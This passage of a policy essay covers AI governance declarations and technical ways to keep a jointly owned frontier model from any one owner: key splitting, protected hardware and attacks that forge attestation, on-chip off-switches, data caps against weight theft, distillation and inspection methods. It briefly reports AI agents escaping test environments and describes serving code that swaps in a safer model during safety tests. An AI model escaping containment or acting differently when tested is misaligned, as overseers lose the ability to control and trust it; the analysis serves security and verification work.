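| Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway | Signed | Signed |
| Germany | Signed | Did not sign |
| Britain, France, Japan | Did not sign | Signed |
| United States, China, India | Did not sign | Did not sign |

Developers who signed in Paris promised to disclose their models' capabilities and known risks, and to have mechanisms for shutting down models "within their control," including during training and internal use. The shutdown promise is the most useful one for a joint project because it covers the period before release. However, it doesn't cover copies of the weights that a partner holds, so each partner would need to make the same promise.

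Other passages are much weaker. Developers will support outside evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". On incidents, the signatories see value in exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help, which falls well short of the international body the September signatories had in mind. The weaker wording may have made the text easier for Britain, France and Japan to accept, though they did not necessarily object to the earlier wording because it was stronger.

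The declaration could also increase leakage. The signatories agreed to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations and to create a public repository. The repository might include protocols for red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) and the results of stress tests. Thurnherr proposes that officials decide case by case whether to share detailed test methods, even among government institutes. The risk of leakage therefore depends largely on who decides what counts as sensitive, which the declaration does not settle.

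The Paris Declaration contains no binding safety obligations. It provides no court, inspectors, penalties or ratification procedure. The signatories commit to strict compliance with safety standards that national authorities establish or recognise, under those authorities' oversight, but any legal force would come from national law. A company in a country without such standards would have promised very little.

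The two countries with the most computing power for AI have stayed out of both statements. Three leading American AI companies, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI, are on the Paris list, but the US government did not sign. In September 2025 American officials told the UN Security Council that they rejected centralised international control of AI. The US government has been willing to use its own powers, however, and the licence requirement it imposed on Anthropic in June 2026 bound the company far more tightly than anything Anthropic signed in Paris.

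No Chinese company signed the Paris Declaration either. China has promoted its own institution, the World AI Cooperation Organization, which it proposed in Shanghai in July 2025. The title of Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) suggests that the two governments have since moved further apart. Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, said in September that he wanted to broker a global agreement during Britain's coming G20 presidency, for which he would need to persuade both governments.

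## Keeping a jointly owned AI model from its owners

Microsoft reportedly tested GPT-4 in India without clearance from the safety board it shared with OpenAI. It could do so because it had the model. A joint project could try to ensure that no partner can run the model alone. Cryptography can do this quite well for a model in storage, but a model in use is much harder to protect.

### Splitting a key among the partners

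Threshold secret sharing divides a secret into n shares so that any t of them can recover it, while fewer than t reveal nothing about it. The cryptographer Adi Shamir published the standard method in 1979. Its simplest form relies on the fact that it takes two points to determine a straight line.

Suppose three partners want any two of them to be able to recover the secret number 5. They use only the numbers 0 to 10 and start again at 0 after 10. Someone picks a random slope, say 3, and draws the line y = 5 + 3x, so the secret is the height of the line at x = 0. Partners 1, 2 and 3 receive the heights at x = 1, 2 and 3. These are 8, 11 and 14, which count as 8, 0 and 3.

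Together, partners 1 and 2 can see that the line goes from 8 to 0 in one step, which is a rise of 3 on this clock. They step back 3 from 8 and find the secret, 5. Partner 1 alone knows only that the line's height is 8 at x = 1. Every secret from 0 to 10 fits that fact, each with a different slope, and all the slopes were equally likely, so partner 1 knows no more about the secret than an outsider.

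Higher thresholds use a curve that takes more points to determine. The partners would normally encrypt the weights with a short key and split the key rather than the weights, so that anyone could store the encrypted file.

In MacAskill's plan for Forethought, the nine founders could combine their parts of the encrypted weights only if at least six of them agreed. Six allies could therefore decrypt the model without the United States, even though the United States has 52 per cent of the votes and can block any decision to do so. The United States would need five allies to decrypt the model, and any four founders could prevent decryption by refusing.

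This imbalance may be partly intentional, because the plan uses encryption to guard against an American takeover. The United States might still refuse to fund a model that its partners could unlock without it. One solution would be to split the key into two parts, both needed for every decryption. The United States would hold one part, and the other would be shared among the eight allies so that any five could recover it.

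Splitting the key also creates a risk of losing the model. If four founders lost or destroyed their shares, nobody could open the stored copy. A founder that left would keep its share. The others could encrypt the weights again with a new key, but the old shares would still open any old copy that someone had kept.

### Protecting a model while it runs

Chips have to multiply by the weights to produce an answer, and methods for computing on encrypted data are far too slow for a large model, so someone must decrypt the weights before the model can run. Anyone who can read the chips' memory while the model runs can take the weights, no matter how many partners had to agree to decrypt them.

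Protected hardware is meant to close this gap by keeping a computer's operator out of part of its memory. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes how Nvidia's current AI chips do this together with a protected processor. The system encrypts the links between the chips and shields the weights, questions and answers from the operating system. It also provides attestation, a signed report of the software the machine has loaded, which a remote user can check before sending the machine anything secret.

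Nine founders could use attestation to run a model together. Each would send its share of the key only to a machine that passed the check, and the machine would combine the shares inside the protected area, where no founder could see the whole key.

This arrangement fails if the machine's operator can forge the report. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) built a device that sits on the connection between a server's processor and its memory. It cost under $1,000, while an earlier estimate for such equipment was about $170,000. Intel's encryption always turns the same data at the same place in memory into the same scrambled text, so the researchers could recognise repeated values and work out the key that signs the reports. They could then sign a report for any machine, and they passed Nvidia's check while running programs with no protection.

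A state hosting a joint project could use the same method to receive its partners' key shares on an unprotected computer and copy the weights. Intel and AMD do not claim to protect against someone with physical access, and Intel has said it cannot fix the weakness in existing processors with an update. The researchers conclude that users must trust whoever runs the site, which is what joint owners want to avoid.

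Some attacks don't require physical access. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes using software alone to extract the root secret from one generation of AMD's server processors. Such flaws affect particular products, and manufacturers can fix them in later ones. But those fixes would not recover weights already stolen from a partner that relied on the flawed hardware.

Partners could accept only machines on an agreed list, in buildings they had inspected. They could also check a chip's location by timing its replies to nearby servers, since signals take longer to travel farther. *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (Dorsey, 2026) reports demonstrations of this on Nvidia's H100 chips. The check would reveal that someone had moved a chip abroad, but not that the host was tampering with it inside the inspected building.

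### Off-switches held by several states

MacAskill also wants every founding country to be able to shut down the data centres. A switch that cuts the power would be easy to build, but the host controls the building and could disconnect the switch.

A switch inside the chips would be harder to disable. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) explains that such a switch has to stop the chip automatically unless the chip keeps receiving permission to continue, because the chip's owner could block a signal to stop.

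Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, proposes a chip with thousands of small security circuits, each controlling some essential function. A circuit generates a random number and sends it to an authority, which returns a signed licence for that number. The random number prevents the owner from reusing a licence. A valid licence adds to the circuit's allowance, and each operation uses some of it. When the allowance runs out, the function stops. An attacker would have to disable most of the circuits without damaging the chip. Including 10,000 circuits would take only about 0.5 per cent of the transistors on an H100.

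The authority could consist of several states that have to sign together. If renewing the licence took six of nine signatures, any four founders could stop the chips. If it took all nine, any founder could stop them alone, which would let the most cautious founder veto a dangerous training run but would also let a founder shut down the project to win an unrelated dispute.

Licence length involves a similar trade-off. Petrie suggests that licences should last long enough, perhaps several days, for the project to repair a broken connection, but a member that seized the data centre could then use the chips for the same number of days.

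Nobody has built these chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) cites an estimate that leading chip makers would need 18 months to four years to develop such on-chip controls, which would then take another four years to spread widely enough. Chip makers may not want to build them. NVIDIA's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, published in August 2025, states that its chips do not and should not have kill switches. Even a perfect switch in the project's own chips would not stop someone from running a stolen copy of the weights on other chips.

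### Limiting the data that leaves the building

A model's weights are much larger than the text it produces, so a limit on outgoing data can let answers out while making it very slow to copy the model. The limit works however the thief got in because, as *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) points out, if only 10 gigabytes leave a data centre, nobody can have stolen more than 10 gigabytes over its network.

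In May 2025 Anthropic reported that it had introduced preliminary limits on outbound data, along with a rule that two people must approve access to model weights. It designed these protections mainly against criminals and other non-state attackers. The draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) aims to stop the most capable states. It would keep the weights in an isolated area and use hardware to cap the data leaving it, so that the cap holds even if nobody notices the theft.

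Larger models take longer to steal, but thieves can shrink a model first. In *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) shrank a small model about 16-fold by storing its weights much less precisely. After some retraining, it scored 54.9 per cent on a general knowledge test, 1.6 points below the original. Shrinking a model nearly five times larger about tenfold, with less retraining, cut its score from 70.5 to 48.5 per cent. Brown and colleagues expect very large models to shrink more easily, but they did not run the full test on one.

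Thieves can also hide stolen data in the model's ordinary answers, for example by slightly changing the wording. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) presents a defence that recomputes answers on a separate trusted server, using the same random numbers as the original, to expose word choices the model would have been unlikely to make. For an open model with 30 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights), the check left less than 0.5 per cent of outgoing data usable by a thief.

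Brown and colleagues use a model with 1.8 trillion parameters as a stand-in for GPT-4. At two bytes per parameter, its weights take up 3,600 gigabytes, or 225 gigabytes if compressed 16-fold. The table shows how long a thief would need to copy them.

| Data leaving each day | Share the thief can use | Full weights | Weights shrunk 16-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 GB | All | 3.6 days | 5.4 hours |
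| 1,000 GB | 0.5% | 720 days | 45 days |
| 10 GB | All | 360 days | 22.5 days |
| 10 GB | 0.5% | 197 years | 12 years |

A cap and a check on answers are thus much stronger together than either is alone. But a thief who is slowed down may still not be caught. If the chance of detection is 0.1 per cent each day, as Brown and colleagues assume, a thief who needs 360 days succeeds about 70 per cent of the time. The delay matters mainly because the model may be out of date by the time it is stolen. Anthropic's lead with Mythos Preview was about seven months, so a theft that took 22 days would have captured most of the model's value.

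Limits on moving data would also complicate a project spread over several countries. Thiergart and colleagues would keep each protected area in one building and require staff to carry larger transfers between buildings on encrypted drives. They warn that this may make it impossible to train one model across several sites. MacAskill's project would therefore probably have to train each model in one country and send encrypted copies to others for use. Each additional host country would gain physical access to machines running the model.

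### Who works in the building

A cap on network traffic does not stop an employee from walking out with a drive, and 225 gigabytes fits on one smaller than a thumb. Thiergart and colleagues propose sorting staff into five levels by access. People at the highest level would undergo interviews and new checks every 13 months, and nobody would work alone in the most sensitive areas. FDO, Khan's employer, did not effectively recheck its staff at regular intervals.

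The draft concedes that private companies cannot vet people as thoroughly as governments can, and that a project may need a government's help. A joint project would have to decide which government to rely on. The Manhattan Project relied on British vetting and admitted Klaus Fuchs, a Soviet spy. The partners could let each government check every candidate, and require the two people in any sensitive area to come from different member states. A spy would then need an accomplice from another country, although two states could still conspire.

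If the host sent soldiers into the building, the staff could not keep them out, but a switch that cut the power would erase the decrypted weights from the chips. The host would then have only the encrypted copy, which it could not open without the other founders' key shares. The switch would have to work within minutes, before anyone could copy the weights from the running machines.

The project must also guard against the model itself, because capable AI agents broke out of test environments in 2026. The draft standard treats a model that tries to escape as another kind of insider but leaves specific defences for later versions. Its planners want companies to be able to reach this level of security by 2028 or 2029, so a joint project that started now could not count on it.

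### What a partner can take without the weights

In distillation, a developer trains one model to imitate another by using the other model's answers as training examples. Distillation requires only the right to ask the model questions, one of the main benefits members of a joint project would expect.

When the Chinese company DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 in January 2025, it reported that it had also trained a much smaller model on 800,000 examples produced with R1. The smaller model had 32 billion parameters, compared with R1's 671 billion. It solved 72.6 per cent of the problems in a 2024 American mathematics competition, and R1 solved 79.8 per cent. When DeepSeek trained the same small model by trial and error, without R1's answers, it solved 47 per cent.

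DeepSeek could use R1's full written reasoning, which an outsider might not see. Brown and colleagues note that models copied only by querying the original usually perform significantly worse than it does. Mathematics may also be easier to imitate than skills such as hacking, which involve long sequences of actions. But distillation needs very little data. If each of the 800,000 examples took up 20 kilobytes, they would total 16 gigabytes. Someone could copy that out in two days under the 10-gigabyte daily cap, compared with about a year for the full weights.

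The project could hide the model's reasoning, limit how many questions each member asks, and look for suspicious patterns. Thiergart and colleagues suggest removing the reasoning before answers leave the protected area. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* proposes a stricter arrangement for the most capable models. These models would answer only short questions from a weaker model, with a tight limit on the number of bits they send, and the weaker model would write the text that users see. This would slow both theft and distillation, but members might feel they were getting too little for their money.

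Encryption does not protect training know-how. Researchers who have worked on the project know which methods succeeded and, just as usefully, which failed. In the Chinese car industry, people changing jobs accounted for an estimated 34 per cent of the leakage to joint-venture partners. The project could divide the work so that few people know all of it, and the draft standard would restrict what staff with the most access do after they leave. This would be hard to enforce against a researcher who returned home to advise a member government.

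Keeping partners' researchers out would prevent more of this leakage, but the partners would then need another way to check whether the project was obeying its rules.

### Checking the rules without seeing the model

Nuclear inspectors can use a yes-or-no measurement on a pipe to learn whether a centrifuge plant is making bomb-grade uranium. Researchers have designed similar checks for AI, though these checks are at very different stages of development.

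| Method | What the inspector learns | How far it has come |
|---|---|---|
| Readings of power, network traffic and chip use | Whether a data centre is training a model | Tested: 95 per cent accurate with cooperative operators |
| Recomputing a sample of answers | Whether the declared model produced them | Tested on open models with 3 billion to 30 billion parameters |
| Recomputing parts of a training run | Whether the declared run took place | Research protocols, with known ways to cheat |
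| Mathematical proof of each answer | That the computation was correct, and nothing else | Works, but far too slow for large models |
| Surprise challenges to random chips | Whether each chip is busy | Proposal |
| Tamper-proof counters in chips | How much computing a run used | No working prototype |

The first method is the closest to practical use. Training a large model keeps many chips busy at once and moves a lot of data between them, which leaves a recognisable pattern. The 95 per cent result covers ten types of model, but Ansari notes that nobody has systematically tested whether an operator could disguise training as something else. The method also works less well when a developer spreads training over several providers.

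Recomputation gives stronger evidence. A developer saves copies of the model at intervals during training. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes how an inspector could pick random pairs of consecutive copies and repeat the training between them. If the developer had falsified 10 of 1,000 intervals, checking 100 would catch at least one about 65 per cent of the time. The inspector could also rerun a sample of the model's answers to check that the project was using the model it had declared.

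A dishonest developer might cheat through its code. Its training program could overwrite the weights with values prepared earlier, and repeating the run would then produce the same false result. Its program for answering questions could switch to a safer model whenever a question looked like a safety test. Someone therefore has to examine the code too, which exposes the methods the developer wants to protect.

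One way around this is to run the recomputation on a machine that both sides trust, which has access to the weights and code but reports only whether they pass. *PAL*M* (2026) describes how protected hardware could similarly certify facts about a model to outsiders. Its design assumes that the hardware is sound and doesn't cover physical attacks, so forged reports like those in the TEE.fail experiments would defeat it. The inspectors and the developer would therefore have to guard the machine together.

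Zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone prove mathematically that a computation was correct without revealing its contents, would avoid the need for a trusted machine, but they are slow. Rinberg and colleagues report that a proof for a model the size of Llama 2, which Meta released in 2023, takes hundreds to thousands of seconds for each token, or fragment of a word. At 100 seconds per token, a 500-token answer would take nearly 14 hours.

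The surprise challenges that Belfield describes reveal much less. An inspector sends a puzzle to a random chip, and a chip that is secretly busy cannot answer in time. The inspector learns nothing about the work itself, which protects the developer's secrets but also means the inspector cannot tell whether a busy chip is training a forbidden model or answering customers' questions.

Partners could also make large training runs impractical in data centers meant only for running models. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) discusses dividing the chips into small groups with slow connections between them. Training one large model across the groups requires far more traffic between them than answering questions does. If each exchange of model updates took ten hours, training might not be worth attempting. Inspectors could check the cables without seeing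 any weights or code, but they would have to return to make sure nobody had added faster ones.

All these checks need access to a known site. A member could secretly train a model elsewhere, and inspectors would have to find the building, perhaps from its electricity use or its heat seen from above. Counters and licences built into every advanced chip would make secret sites much less useful, but Ansari finds that these mechanisms, which a treaty needs most, are the least developed. He argues that they need only make tampering evident, as nuclear seals do. The mechanisms depend on a few companies making all the best chips, and he warns that this may no longer be true by the time the mechanisms are ready.
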